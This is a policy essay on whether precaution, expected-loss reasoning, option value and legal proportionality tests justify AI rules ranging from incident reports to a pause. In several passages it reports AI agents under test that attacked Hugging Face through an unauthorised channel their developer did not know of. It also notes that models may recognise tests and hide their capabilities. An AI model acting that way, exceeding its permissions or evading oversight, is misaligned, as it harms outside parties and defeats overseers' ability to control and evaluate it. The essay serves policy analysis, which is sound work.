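Maximin favours halting if a government can count on everyone else to halt too. Otherwise, halting and continuing have the same worst case, so maximin gives the government no reason to prefer either. This holds even though a less careful rival might make disaster more likely, because maximin does not take likelihood into account.

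### Whether people care little about the gains

The condition about gains is the hardest for AI to meet. Gardiner thinks climate policy meets it because the world economy could manage the cost of stabilising emissions. Sunstein doubts this. He writes that eliminating AI's worst cases would also mean losing "extraordinary gains in terms of money, health, safety and more", which matter a great deal to someone with a disease that AI might help to cure.

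The economist Jonathan Aldred defends the condition by arguing that people may care little about the gains because some outcomes are so bad that no gain, however large, could make up for them. Extinction is a plausible example, since nobody would be left to enjoy the cures. Yet people accept a small chance of their own death for the convenience of driving. A defender of Aldred's reading can reply that risking everyone's life is different, especially when most people have not agreed to it. That is a reasonable moral position, but it is no longer a claim about how much people value what AI could give them.

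Sunstein also argues that if the gains were unimportant, the principle would be trivial, because anyone would pay $1 to remove an unknown chance of catastrophe. He would replace the condition with a rough comparison of how much worse one worst case is than the other and how much a government would lose by avoiding the worse one. Suppose a new technology could bring $2 billion a year in net benefits or, at worst, a net loss of $10 million. Banning it to avoid the possible loss would be foolish, even if nobody knew the odds. He adds that a society that spent heavily on every hazard with a catastrophic worst case might have nothing left for milder hazards that were almost certain to happen.

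Although he is known as the leading critic of the precautionary principle, he considers strong protective measures reasonable when a catastrophe has an unknown probability and it would be imprudent to wait and learn more. He names AI as a possible case, and he accepts that governments may end up taking too many precautions ("well, so be it").

How much a government gives up depends on the measure as well as the technology, and modest rules would sacrifice very little. Maximin is still a poor argument for them, because the worst case could still happen. A company could publish an excellent risk assessment and still lose control of its model. Under strict maximin, a rule that cuts the chance of extinction from 2 percent to 1 percent is no improvement, because extinction remains the worst outcome either way.

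Gardiner's principle is therefore hard to apply to AI. The measures that give up little enough to meet his condition about gains mostly fail to remove the worst case. A worldwide halt might remove it for as long as the halt lasted, but would sacrifice gains that many people value highly. One could relax the principle to favour anything that makes the worst case less likely, but a government would then need at least a rough idea of how much less likely, which is the kind of judgment maximin was supposed to make unnecessary. *There is no core to precaution* argues that no single decision rule can capture precaution, and that a set of practices from navigation matches people's intuitions better than Gardiner's principle does. If so, a government can have good reasons for caution that maximin does not express.

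### A duty under international law

Druzin and colleagues make a more ambitious claim. They argue that international law already obliges states to regulate AI in order to reduce the risk of extinction. Their case rests on four premises:

1. The precautionary principle is a general principle of international law.
2. It now covers any existential threat to humanity, including threats that have nothing to do with the environment.
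3. AI may pose such a threat, although scientists disagree about whether the threat exists.
4. The human right to life requires states to protect people from threats to life, even uncertain ones.

Druzin and colleagues acknowledge that lawyers still debate the principle's exact legal content. The principle has treaty status in the European Union, and EU courts have worked out what evidence it requires, but EU treaties do not bind other countries. The second premise needs a further step because Principle 15 is expressly about protecting the environment.

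The third premise relies on a very low standard of evidence. Druzin and colleagues write that people generally agree the risk is above zero, but so is the risk of almost any disaster one can describe. They also overstate the survey evidence by combining findings from two different groups. They report that over a third of AI researchers in a 2022 survey thought AI could cause a catastrophe as bad as nuclear war, and that these respondents put the chance of extinction at 10 percent or more. The first finding comes from the survey of computational linguists and the second from the AI Impacts survey.

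The right to life may be a better foundation than the precautionary principle because it does not require extending an environmental rule to AI. But a duty to protect life from AI would not determine whether a state must require incident reports, license developers or stop them. Druzin and colleagues criticize existing rules for not addressing AI as an existential threat. California and the EU have since adopted measures on loss of control, and a government with such measures could argue that it has begun to meet the duty.

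### The case for permission by default

Adam Thierer, a policy analyst, thinks precaution is the wrong starting point for AI. In the Technology Liberation Front's *The Proper Governance Default for AI* (2022), he argues that governments should generally allow people to experiment with new technology and deal with problems as they appear. His main reason is that engineers learn from failure. If the law forbids trials until somebody has proved them safe, society loses both the invention and the knowledge that would have made it safer. Advance rules can also miss harms that become visible only through use.

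This is persuasive for most software, where a company can correct a mistake after a few customers complain, but not for a mistake that nobody survives or can reverse. Thierer partly allows for this. He accepts extreme precautionary controls for harms that are highly probable, immediate, irreversible or catastrophic, and gives autonomous weapons as an example. His disagreement with the narrower versions of the principle is therefore mainly about whether frontier AI qualifies for such controls. He wrote in May 2022, before ChatGPT, and considered the vast majority of AI applications far too ordinary to qualify. He may well be right about that majority, but recent laws on catastrophic risk cover only a handful of the most capable models.

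In the AEI paper, Bronwyn Howell objects to the method of regulation. The EU's AI Act sorts applications by the risk officials expect from them and places the heaviest duties on the riskiest. In Howell's view, this precautionary approach came from older "big data" systems and does not suit generative models such as ChatGPT and Claude, which work differently. She would prefer rules for specific applications.

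It is hard to list in advance everything people will do with a general-purpose model. This is also a problem for rules about applications, because some of the gravest dangers do not belong to any one application. OpenAI was still testing the agents that attacked Hugging Face, and they were not part of a medical device or a hiring tool. A rule that applied only to finished applications would not have covered them.

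### Which measures each version supports

A government needs only the Rio version to defend risk assessments, incident reports and independent tests. These measures are fairly cheap and would be useful even if the most extreme dangers turned out to be imaginary. The Rio version does not prove that any of them works, but under it, the lack of a past catastrophe is not a sufficient argument against them.

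A licensing system, in which developers must demonstrate safety before release, needs something like the Wingspread version of the precautionary principle. Such a system is defensible if regulators ask for evidence that a developer could realistically produce, such as proof that its safeguards withstand expert attempts to break them. Demanding proof that a model could never cause harm would amount to a ban.

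Only the versions of the principle designed for catastrophic risks could support a halt to AI training. Taleb and colleagues' rule would justify a halt if the risk of ruin were genuine, and Gardiner's would justify one if people could accept losing AI's benefits. Neither gives a single country much reason to stop while others continue. The case is stronger for a halt by all the leading developers, but it still depends on a contested judgment about what those benefits are worth.

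How long a precaution should last depends on the reason for it. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* distinguishes two grounds for giving extra weight to bad outcomes. One is that nobody knows the odds, so it is safer to assume they are unfavourable. The other is that worse outcomes deserve more attention even when the odds are known. A government that restricts AI on the first ground should relax the rules if good evidence shows that the danger is small, so it has reason to fund research that could provide such evidence. A government acting on the second ground might keep some restrictions even after learning that the chance of disaster is low. Whether it is wise to wait for better evidence before imposing costly rules depends partly on the option value of waiting, which is what a government gains by keeping its choices open until it knows more.

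## Weighing expected losses, costs and the value of waiting

A government that can estimate roughly how much a rule would reduce a danger does not need a special principle for catastrophes, because it can compare expected losses with and without the rule. If the rule lowers the probability of a disaster by Δp, the disaster would cause a loss L, and the rule costs C, then the rule pays for itself when

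Δp × L > C.

Usually nobody can estimate Δp with much confidence. Officials can instead calculate how large Δp would have to be for the rule to break even, which is C divided by L. They still have to judge whether the rule would achieve that much, but this is often easier than estimating Δp directly.

### A break-even example

US agencies put a money value on small reductions in the risk of death, based partly on the extra wages that workers demand for dangerous jobs. In 2022, agencies were using $10 million to $12 million per death prevented, according to the White House Office of Management and Budget's draft guidance on analysing new rules (OMB, 2023). They raise the figure as prices and incomes rise, so $13 million is a reasonable assumption for 2026.

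At $13 million per life, a disaster that killed a million people would be a loss of $13 trillion, not counting property damage. A rule costing $1 billion a year would break even if it lowered the yearly probability of such a disaster by 1 in 13,000. If all the victims were American, the rule would cost each of about 340 million people $3 a year and lower each person's yearly chance of dying by about 1 in 4.4 million.

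The less effective a rule is, the more likely the disaster must be to justify the rule's cost. A rule that would prevent one in ten such disasters breaks even when their yearly probability is 1 in 1,300. If the rule were half as effective, the probability would have to be 1 in 650.

| Yearly cost of the rule | Share of disasters it prevents | Yearly probability at which it breaks even |
|---|---|---|
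| $1 billion | 10% | 1 in 1,300 |
| $1 billion | 5% | 1 in 650 |
| $100 billion | 10% | 1 in 13 |
| $100 billion | 5% | 1 in 6.5 |

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel's median forecasts for AI killing more than a tenth of humanity by 2050 imply an annual chance of very roughly 1 in 500 with rapid AI progress and 1 in 2,400 with slow progress. A disaster that kills at least a million people must be at least as likely. At the higher figure, the $1 billion rule passes even if it prevents only one disaster in 20, but the $100 billion rule fails unless the disasters it prevents would kill far more than a million people.

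The cost of the rule has to include the value of everything it stops people from doing, which could be enormous for a measure that slows AI itself. The same panel expected about 1.1 million fewer deaths from three major diseases in 2050 with rapid progress than with slow progress, and at $13 million each, those lives are worth over $14 trillion. A slowdown might cause only part of that difference, but anyone who counts a million deaths from an AI disaster at full value has to count deaths from delay the same way.

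A break-even figure also does not show that the rule would achieve the required reduction in risk. OMB warned agencies not to give the impression that net benefits are certain when they are not. Nobody could detect a reduction of 1 in 13,000, even if it sounds easy to achieve, and a badly designed rule might raise the probability of catastrophe by the same amount. The calculation is therefore most useful when there is independent reason to think the rule helps, such as evidence that similar reporting duties have prevented accidents in other industries.

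### What a government gains by waiting

The basic test assumes that a government decides only once, but often it can postpone the decision and learn more. In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, showed that the option to wait changes the answer when one of the choices is irreversible. Arrow and Fisher were writing about the development of wild land, which a government can postpone but cannot undo.

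Suppose a government must decide whether to let a company release a new kind of AI model. The model has a 90 percent chance of being safe and a 10 percent chance of being dangerous. If it is safe, releasing it brings $10 billion of benefits in each of two periods. If it is dangerous, releasing it causes $120 billion of irreversible harm. Researchers will know which is true by the start of the second period.

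- **Release now:** the expected value is 0.9 × $20 billion − 0.1 × $120 billion, or $6 billion.
- **Never release:** the expected value is zero.
- **Wait, then release only if the model is safe:** the expected value is 0.9 × $10 billion, or $9 billion.

A government that compared only releasing and banning the model would release it. Waiting is worth $3 billion more than releasing it, even though waiting gives up a period of benefits. This difference is the option value of keeping the choice open. The calculation uses plain averages, so the result does not depend on giving disasters extra weight.

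Waiting is better here only because the harm is irreversible and waiting produces good evidence. If the government could withdraw a dangerous model after $20 billion of harm, releasing it immediately would be worth $16 billion. If researchers learned nothing in the meantime, waiting would leave the danger unchanged and reduce the benefits left to gain. If tests caught only half of dangerous models, waiting would be worth $3 billion, less than releasing at once. In this example, a test has to catch at least three-quarters of dangerous models to justify the delay, a demanding standard if models can recognise tests and hide what they can do.

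Some AI decisions fit the example much better than others. A company that runs a model on its own computers can usually switch it off, but if it publishes the model for anyone to download, it cannot get the copies back. The case for waiting is therefore stronger when the decision is whether to publish.

### When the rule is hard to undo

Rules can be irreversible too. Suppose a law would cost $10 billion in each of two periods and could never be repealed. There is a 10 percent chance of a danger that would do $240 billion of harm in the second period, and the law would prevent all of it. Passing the law now has an expected value of $4 billion. Waiting one period for the evidence, and passing the law only if the danger is real, has an expected value of $23 billion. Here option value favours delaying the law.

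But if the harm would strike in the first period, waiting would be too late, and it would be better to pass the law at once. Letting the legislature repeal the law after one period if the danger proved unreal would then raise the law's value from $4 billion to $13 billion. A government that expects to learn more therefore has good reason to make its early rules easy to repeal.

A legislature may not find it easy to revise or repeal a rule once it is in place. *Regulatory real options*, from the Center for Growth and Opportunity at Utah State University, cites a Deloitte estimate that 67.4 percent of US regulations have never been updated, and notes that Congress repeatedly extended parts of the USA Patriot Act that were due to expire in 2005. These are fair warnings, though a rule can go unchanged because it works. New York's legislature amended the RAISE Act before it took effect, so at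 least some AI laws can be changed after they pass.

Lost innovation can be just as hard to recover. Gans (2024) cites a finding by Galasso and Luo that implant patenting fell by 35 percent after courts looked likely to extend product liability. The prospect of a stricter rule may have been enough to discourage inventors, and repealing a rule later does not bring back the work they would have done.

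Advocates on either side can therefore appeal to option value, but this doesn't settle the dispute unless they specify which loss would be permanent and how soon the evidence will arrive. *Radical Optionality*, an online essay on governing AI, offers one way to protect both kinds of option. It argues that governments should now build the capacity to regulate, whether they are optimistic or pessimistic about AI. For example, having staff who can test models would help a government act quickly if the danger proves real. Such capacity is worth having only if officials would use it and a crisis would leave them time to do so.

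### How fast to adopt a risky technology

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models irreversibility across a whole economy. Each industry can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have disastrous uses. If it does, some industries that adopted it can't switch back, and the damage they do is proportional to how powerful the technology has become.

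Nobody knows at first whether a disaster will happen, but each year without one makes it less likely that one ever will. In the main example, the initial probability of a disaster is 20 percent, and if one is going to happen, it arrives after 20 years on average. By Bayes' rule, the probability falls to about 8 percent after 20 years without a disaster and to about 3 percent after 40. The best policy is to adopt AI first in the industries where misuse would do the least damage, then in the others as confidence grows.

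Acemoglu and Lensman assume that damage would be one to five times what an industry produces, and that half of the adopting industries could not switch back. On these assumptions, full adoption should take about 40 years if the new technology adds 0.6 percentage points a year to growth, and almost 60 years if it adds 1.8 points.

There are two reasons a more productive technology should spread more slowly, though this seems odd. It does more damage when people misuse it. Also, when output grows quickly, most of the benefits lie far in the future, so a few years' delay sacrifices relatively little. But if the damage would be smaller than the technology's output, faster growth is a reason to adopt sooner.

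In the model, unregulated companies adopt the technology too fast because they bear only part of the damage it does. A tax on each industry's use of the technology could correct this if regulators knew how much harm that use might do. Without that knowledge, a government could still help by keeping the technology out of the most dangerous industries until the risk has fallen.

The figures of 40 and 60 years are illustrative and would be a poor basis for a timetable. The initial 20 percent is double a survey median of about 10 percent for existential risk, to allow for lesser disasters. The model also works only if the new technology's growth rate stays below the discount rate, which is how much less people value output for each year it is delayed. The discount rate is 4 percent in the example, so the model cannot describe the explosive growth some people expect from AI.

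A more important assumption is that society learns about the danger at the same speed regardless of how many industries use the technology. If people discover misuse mainly once the technology is in use, slower adoption also delays the evidence. Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge that this could justify early experiments in a few industries, and that faster adoption could become the best policy if regulation prevented misuse. Their model is also about adoption, so it has little bearing on dangers that arise while a company is still training or testing an AI system, as in the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face.

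### How much to spend on reducing the risk

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the economist Charles Jones (2025) takes AI development as given and asks how much of its income a country should spend on making it safer. If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1 percent chance of death is worth $100,000 to the average American, more than a year's income per person (about $85,000). The United States gave up about 4 percent of a year's output in response to Covid-19, which killed roughly 0.3 percent of those at risk. Jones cautions that nobody has shown 4 percent was the optimal amount, but he takes it as a sign that spending large sums on AI safety is not absurd.

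Jones's model assumes a 1 percent chance of extinction at a single moment ten years from now. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and spending an entire year's national income would remove half of the removable part. The model gives no weight to future generations. On these assumptions, Jones calculates that the country should spend 15.8 percent of its income every year for ten years, which would lower the risk from 1 percent to 0.67 percent.

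The best amount to spend depends a lot on the inputs. It falls to 8.3 percent of income a year if the initial risk is half as large, and to 5.9 percent if spending can remove only a fifth of the risk. It rises to 29.5 percent if people also care about one future generation the size of the present population. Jones also ran 10 million simulations with inputs drawn from wide ranges. The best amount averaged 8.1 percent, but it was zero in a third of the simulations because the risk was very small or money did little to reduce it.

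These figures look much too high, even on Jones's own valuation of life. Someone who gave up 15.8 percent of an $85,000 income for ten years would pay about $134,000. In return, their chance of dying would fall by a third of a percentage point, which is worth about $33,000 at $10 million per life. The March 2025 version of the model seems to include the benefit of ten years' spending but the cost of only one. If all ten years of costs were included, even the first and most effective dollar would return only about 40 cents, and the best choice in the main example would be to spend nothing.

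This problem does not undermine the model's reasoning. Removing a 1 percent risk of extinction would still be worth $100,000 to each person, or almost 12 percent of income a year for a decade, if anyone knew how to do it. The answer depends on how much safety each dollar buys. Jones had no data on that, so he tried a wide range of values. Even a very small reduction in risk can justify a cheap rule. If a disaster would kill every American, a $1 billion rule would break even by lowering the disaster's yearly probability by about 1 in 4.4 million, at the $13 million per life used earlier. Spending trillions of dollars would require far stronger evidence that the money would reduce the risk.

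In an earlier model, Jones asked how large a risk of extinction people should accept in exchange for much faster growth. He found that fairly large risks could be worth taking if AI also helped people live longer. An online extension of that work, *‘The AI Dilemma’*, adds the possibility of growth without advanced AI. This weakens the case for accepting high risk, because people could become richer and healthier by safer means.

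### Whether tiny probabilities could justify anything

Critics of expected-loss reasoning worry that anyone can win an argument by describing a large enough disaster. Philosophers call this Pascal's mugging, after a story in which a mugger asks for a man's wallet and promises to return with a vast reward. The man thinks the mugger is almost certainly lying, but however small a probability he gives the promise, the mugger can name a reward large enough to make handing over the wallet look worthwhile. A regulator who accepted every such argument would have to guard against any catastrophe that somebody could imagine.

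Estimates of a few percent are not tiny in this sense. A 2 percent chance is about the chance of drawing the ace of spades from a pack of cards. Even the tournament superforecasters' estimate of 0.38 percent for extinction by 2100 is about 1 in 260, and governments routinely regulate chemicals and aircraft to prevent much less likely deaths. Someone who thinks these estimates are badly wrong is disputing the probabilities themselves.

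The objection is more serious when it concerns the effect of a particular rule. If the total risk is 2 percent and a reporting duty removes a thousandth of it, the reduction is 1 in 50,000. But if the duty drives development towards a less careful company, it might raise the risk by the same amount. Multiplying either number by billions of lives gives an enormous benefit or an enormous harm. The direction of the effect matters far more here than the size of the disaster, so a government needs some account of how the rule would work. An effect shouldn't be ignored just because it is small. A seat belt is very unlikely to save anyone's life on a particular journey, but plenty of evidence shows that seat belts help.

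The mugger also relies on raising the stakes without limit. Some longtermists, who give great weight to the distant future, count the trillions of people who might live if humanity survives, so almost any reduction in extinction risk seems to justify almost any sacrifice. Shulman and Thornley, in *Longtermism’s Limited Role*, argue that democratic governments cannot base policy on this reasoning because it would demand extreme sacrifices from people alive today. They also argue that governments do not need it, since ordinary cost-benefit analysis already supports spending much more on preventing catastrophes. Counting only people now alive limits the possible loss, so a small enough probability of catastrophe no longer matters.

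### Fat tails

Even if losses have a ceiling, rare disasters can account for most of the expected loss. Suppose an AI accident costing $1 billion has a 10 percent chance of happening each year, and each tenfold increase in size makes an accident a tenth as likely. The $1 billion accident adds $100 million to the expected yearly loss, and so does the $10 billion accident, with its 1 percent chance. If the series continues up to $100 quadrillion, roughly the value of everyone alive at $13 million each, the nine sizes of accident add up to $900 million. Of that, $800 million comes from accidents larger than $1 billion. Statisticians call such a distribution fat-tailed. If each tenfold increase in size instead made an accident a hundredth as likely, the total would be only about $111 million, with $100 million of it from the $1 billion accident.

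In 2009, the economist Martin Weitzman applied this kind of distribution to climate change. He argued that limited data leave people with fat-tailed beliefs about how much the planet could warm. He combined this with a standard formula in which losing a dollar hurts more the poorer people are, without limit as their consumption approaches zero. The expected loss is then infinite, which implies that society should give up almost everything it has to reduce the danger. Weitzman took this result as a warning that a cost-benefit analysis can depend almost entirely on what the analyst assumes about the worst outcomes, not as a recommendation to make that sacrifice.

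William Nordhaus, who built some of the most widely used economic models of climate change, replied that the result holds only in the special case where the tail is fat enough and ruin is infinitely bad. If there is any limit to what people would sacrifice to avoid a small chance of ruin, the expected loss is finite and ordinary analysis works again. People seem to have such a limit, since they accept small risks of death for modest benefits.

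Nordhaus seems right that an infinite loss is a product of the formula. Jones, for example, treats extinction as the loss of a large but finite value. But Weitzman's warning still matters for AI. If AI accidents have a fat tail, the average loss from past incidents will understate the expected loss, perhaps greatly, because the worst accidents have not happened yet. Nobody has enough data on serious AI accidents to know how fat the tail is.

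Given such problems, Phillips-Robins (2022) argues in *Catastrophic Risk, Uncertainty, and Agency Analysis* that US agencies should calculate costs and benefits even for extreme risks, rather than adopt the precautionary principle. He would also require them to justify the policy in words whenever the result depends on a very low probability of a very large loss. Outsiders could then see whether an agency had good reasons for believing in the danger or had only multiplied a guess by a huge number.

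### What US guidance requires

Federal agencies follow OMB's *Circular A-4* when they analyse the costs and benefits of major rules. It does not bind Congress or the states, so California and New York did not have to apply it to their AI laws. Phillips-Robins wrote in 2022 that no public analysis had tried to calculate the value of regulating AI systems that might escape human control. He added that the Supreme Court has sometimes let agencies treat small, uncertain risks of disaster as zero.

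OMB rewrote Circular A-4 in 2023. The April draft suggested a break-even analysis for cases where an agency can estimate the damage from a catastrophe but not how much a rule would change its probability. This is roughly the situation with frontier AI. Winter, Van Ardsale and Frazier (2023), in *LawAI's thoughts on proposed updates to U.S. federal benefit-cost analysis*, asked OMB to go further and explicitly cover catastrophic and existential risks, including those far in the future. Another comment, the Center for Growth and Opportunity's *Real Options Analysis Could Help Improve Regulatory Decisions* (2023), objected that the draft recommended calculating option value only in some situations, such as rules on endangered species. It said agencies should routinely consider how hard a rule would be to revoke and what they might learn by postponing it.

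OMB issued the final version of Circular A-4 in November 2023. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A4* (2023) reports that the circular dropped the presumption of risk neutrality, under which a 1 percent chance of losing $1 trillion counted the same as a certain loss of $10 billion. The circular also encouraged pilot projects and rules that produce data for later reviews, and it let agencies count effects on people abroad in some cases.

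On January 31, 2025, President Trump signed an executive order on deregulation that directed OMB to revoke the new version of Circular A-4 and reinstate the 2003 version (White House, 2025). Joseph Cordes, an economist who had reviewed the 2023 draft for OMB, still thinks the 2003 text is out of date. In *Revision of Circular A-4 Is Warranted to Reflect the Advances in Scholarship*, he supports a revision, with some caveats (Cordes, 2026).

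An agency can still do a break-even analysis under the 2003 version, but other changes could affect the result, including a change in whose deaths count. Suppose a disaster that kills a tenth of humanity has a yearly probability of 1 in 2,400, the panel's figure for slow progress. If an agency valued every death at $13 million, a measure costing $100 billion a year would have to prevent about 2 percent of such disasters to break even. If it counted only American deaths, the measure would have to prevent more than half.

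The discount rate matters most for distant dangers. The 2023 version of OMB Circular A-4 set a default of 2 percent a year, while the 2003 version uses 3 and 7 percent. A $13 trillion loss 50 years from now is worth $4.8 trillion today at 2 percent, $3 trillion at 3 percent and only about $440 billion at 7 percent. To justify spending $1 billion today, a rule would have to lower the probability of that loss by about 1 in 4,800 at 2 percent and 1 in 440 at 7 percent. If the disaster would come within ten years, as some people who build AI fear, moving from 2 to 7 percent would raise the required reduction by at most about 60 percent.

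## Proportionality: how much evidence each kind of rule needs

Judges who review safety rules seldom multiply probabilities by losses. In the EU and many individual countries, they apply a proportionality test instead. A rule usually passes if it meets four conditions:

1. The government is pursuing a legitimate aim, such as protecting life.
2. The rule is suitable, meaning that it can actually advance that aim.
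3. The rule is necessary, meaning that no less burdensome rule would work as well.
4. The burden is not out of balance with the benefit.

Hardly anyone denies that preventing mass deaths is a legitimate aim, so disputes about AI rules concern the other three conditions. Whether a rule meets them depends as much on the rule as on the danger. A doctor who hears an odd heartbeat will order a scan immediately but will not operate until she has seen the results. Similarly, a government has to decide whether AI risk is credible enough to justify the particular measure it is considering, not whether the risk is "proved".

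Phillips-Robins fairly objects that nobody can set a threshold of plausibility without going back to probabilities. He suggests that a 0.01 percent chance of a nuclear accident might be acceptable, while a 0.001 percent chance of a new pathogen leaking from a laboratory might not. An official who calls the evidence "credible enough" probably does have a rough number in mind. But she only has to judge whether the danger is above or below the threshold, and for a measure that imposes little burden, the threshold can be so low that even sceptical estimates exceed it.

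### Antibiotics in animal feed

Farmers used to feed antibiotics to healthy animals to make them grow faster. In December 1998 the EU banned four of these drugs as feed additives. It feared that bacteria in the animals would become resistant and pass their resistance on to people, and that related medicines would then stop working. Nobody had established how likely this was. Two manufacturers, Pfizer and Alpharma, sued.

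Pfizer had a respectable case against the ban. Segnana (2002), in *The Precautionary Principle*, recounts that the EU's own scientific committee found no immediate risk to public health in Denmark, which had raised the alarm, and concluded that the Danish data did not justify a ban. Denmark then submitted a study of live rats with new evidence that resistance could spread. The committee replied that the study added nothing new, but the EU imposed the ban.

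Pfizer and Alpharma both lost their cases in September 2002. In *Alpharma Inc. v Council of the European Union* (2002), which follows the same reasoning as the Pfizer judgment, the Court of First Instance held that authorities need not wait until a risk is fully established, but may not act on a "purely hypothetical" risk or on "mere conjecture". Before authorities act, experts must assess the risk as thoroughly as they can, and the available scientific data must adequately support the concern.

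Politicians then decide how much risk is acceptable, considering how severe the harm would be and whether it is reversible. They may reject their experts' advice, but according to Segnana they must give reasons that meet at least the same scientific standard as that advice. Segnana thinks this is the right division of labour, since scientists have no democratic mandate to decide which risks a society should accept.

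By this standard, a government defending an AI rule would do better to cite tests and incidents than estimates of extinction risk. Investigators have studied the cyberattack that OpenAI's agents carried out in July 2026, for example. A survey median of 5 percent is evidence of what researchers believe, but a court could reasonably ask what data support that belief.

The cases support drastic measures less strongly than they appear to. The EU banned only one use of the drugs, and farmers could still raise animals without them. The president of the Court of First Instance (1999) refused to suspend the ban while the cases continued, ruling that economic interests could not outweigh the need to protect public health. That reasoning would not settle a case about halting AI training, because a halt might also harm public health by delaying medical treatments.

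### Lead and benzene

American law has no general proportionality test of this kind, but judges there have also had to decide how much evidence a rule needs. In 1973 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) ordered refiners to reduce the lead in petrol in stages over five years. The Clean Air Act allowed it to regulate additives whose emissions "will endanger" public health, and the manufacturers argued that this required proof of actual harm. The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, rejected that argument by five votes to four in *Ethyl Corporation v. EPA* (1976).

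The majority reasoned that danger depends on both probability and severity, so a "lesser risk of a greater harm" can justify regulation. Conclusive evidence was unavailable because nobody had yet lived a whole life amid so much exhaust, everyone was exposed to some lead from other sources, and experiments on people would have been immoral. The EPA could therefore draw conclusions from imperfect data and suspected relationships, though not from "hunches or wild guesses".

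The judges also compared the lead rule with more disruptive powers under the same Act. Before the EPA could start a nationwide programme requiring every state to control a pollutant, with little regard to cost, it had to find that the pollutant did actual harm. Before it could ban an additive rather than limit its use, it had to find that the replacement would not be equally dangerous. A similar condition for AI would make it much harder for one country to impose a pause, because supporters would have to show that the developers who carried on were no more dangerous than the ones who stopped.

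Lead is an imperfect precedent for AI. Everyone in the case agreed that lead was poisonous in high doses, but they disputed how much harm car exhaust added. With AI, people still dispute whether some of the feared scenarios could happen at all.

Regulators did worse with benzene, an industrial chemical that causes leukaemia at high exposures. In 1978 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) cut the limit in workplace air from 10 parts per million to 1. It had little evidence about exposures as low as 10, but it presumed that no exposure to a cancer-causing chemical is safe, and so chose the lowest limit it thought industry could achieve. The U.S. Supreme Court struck the rule down in 1980.

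Four of the five justices in the U.S. Supreme Court majority held that OSHA must find a "significant" risk before regulating. Three of those four added that the agency must show that such a risk is more likely than not. The fifth, Justice William Rehnquist, thought Congress had wrongly left the agency to decide how much safety was worth the cost.

"More likely than not" applies to the finding that the risk is significant, not to the harm itself. In the leading opinion, a one-in-a-billion chance of death from a drink of water is clearly insignificant, but a reasonable person might well act on a one-in-a-thousand chance of death from regularly breathing petrol fumes. An industry witness had testified that existing benzene levels would kill at most two of 30,000 workers every six years. That is at most about 1 in 2,000 over a 45-year career, so OSHA might have won if it had made the required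 finding. It eventually made the finding and adopted the same limit in 1987, nine years after its first attempt.

Even the tournament superforecasters' 0.38 percent chance of extinction by 2100, about 1 in 260, is larger than the benzene case's one-in-a-thousand example. But an AI agency held to the benzene standard would have difficulty showing that the estimate was credible. The leading opinion allows cautious assumptions if "a body of reputable scientific thought" supports them. Justice Lewis Powell, writing separately, would have let OSHA rely on the weight of expert opinion where nobody could calculate the risk. He would also have rejected any rule whose cost was "wholly disproportionate" to its benefits.

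The most useful passage for AI policy in the leading opinion says that OSHA could require air monitoring and medical tests even at exposures below the legal limit, partly because the results might justify a stricter limit later. An agency may therefore need less evidence for a rule that gathers information than for one that restricts what a company does.

### Why legislatures face a lower bar

The lead and benzene cases were about whether an agency had stayed within the powers Congress had given it. Congress itself has much more freedom. According to the benzene opinion, Congress had required companies to prove that some toxic substances were safe, instead of requiring the government to prove they were dangerous. American courts generally uphold an economic law if legislators had any rational basis for it. They are stricter with laws that restrict speech, which could matter for a ban on publishing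 AI models.

EU judges also give legislators wide latitude. In the antibiotics cases, which fell under farm policy, they would have struck down the ban only if it had been "manifestly inappropriate" to its aim.

SB 53 and the RAISE Act are statutes, so neither state had to make the finding that OSHA failed to make. This is little evidence that the laws are wise, because a court can uphold an unwise law. But it affects how legislators should write stronger ones. If Congress created an agency to license AI models and told it only to keep them "safe", companies could argue, as they did over benzene, that the agency had not shown enough danger. In 1976, judges gave great deference to the EPA's reading of "will endanger", but the new agency could expect less, because the Supreme Court's *Loper Bright* decision of 2024 requires federal judges to decide for themselves what a statute means. A legislature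 that wants an agency to act on incomplete evidence should therefore say so in the law.

### A treaty rule for provisional measures

The WTO's *Agreement on the Application of Sanitary and Phytosanitary Measures* governs how countries restrict trade to protect food safety and animal and plant health. Normally a country needs sufficient scientific evidence to keep such a restriction. When the evidence is insufficient, Article 5.7 lets the country act provisionally on the information it has, but it must look for better evidence and review the measure "within a reasonable period of time". Another article requires that the restriction limit trade no more than is necessary to achieve its aim.

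The agreement does not cover AI safety, but Article 5.7 is a good model for a rule that a government adopts before it knows enough. It allows the government to act on the condition that it also tries to learn more. A country that banned a product and then funded no research on it would break the terms of the exception.

The exception has been hard to use. Vecchione argues in *Is It Possible to Provide Evidence of Insufficient Evidence* that WTO rulings have blocked any real application of the precautionary principle, because a country has to produce evidence that there is not enough evidence. But Prévost (2005) describes the requirements as "rigorous, yet realistic" and as a guard against protectionism. An AI law could avoid some of the difficulty by listing the missing evidence, such as evidence on whether a model that behaves well in tests also behaves well in use. Officials would then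 know what to look for, and companies would know what findings might get the rule relaxed.

### From safety plans to a pause

The evidence a measure needs rises steeply with its cost. The costs in this table are invented. The table assumes ten developers and a disaster that would kill a million people, a loss valued at $13 trillion, as in the earlier break-even example.

| Measure | Assumed yearly cost | Cut in the yearly chance of disaster needed to break even |
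|---|---|---|
| Publishing safety plans and reporting incidents | $80 million | 1 in 160,000 |
| Mandatory outside testing | $300 million | 1 in 43,000 |
| Licensing | $5 billion | 1 in 2,600 |
| Pause | $100 billion | 1 in 130 |

**Publishing safety plans and reporting incidents** mostly takes staff time. The table's figure of $8 million per company would pay for 20 specialists at $400,000 each. That is 1.6 percent of annual revenue for a company at SB 53's $500 million threshold for large developers, and a far smaller share for the leading companies.

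A government needs to show only two things to justify these duties: that the risk of serious harm is credible, and that it knows too little about what happens inside the companies. The July attack is good evidence of both. OpenAI's own leaders did not know that its agents had an unauthorised channel, so outsiders could hardly have known.

The strongest objection is that the duties may not be suitable, because a company can publish an excellent plan and ignore it. This objection is weaker against incident reports, which describe something that has already happened.

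**Mandatory outside testing** costs more because testers need secure computers, skilled staff and access to trade secrets. The table's allowance is $30 million per company. Access can cost little, since the investigators of the July attack needed only six days at OpenAI's premises.

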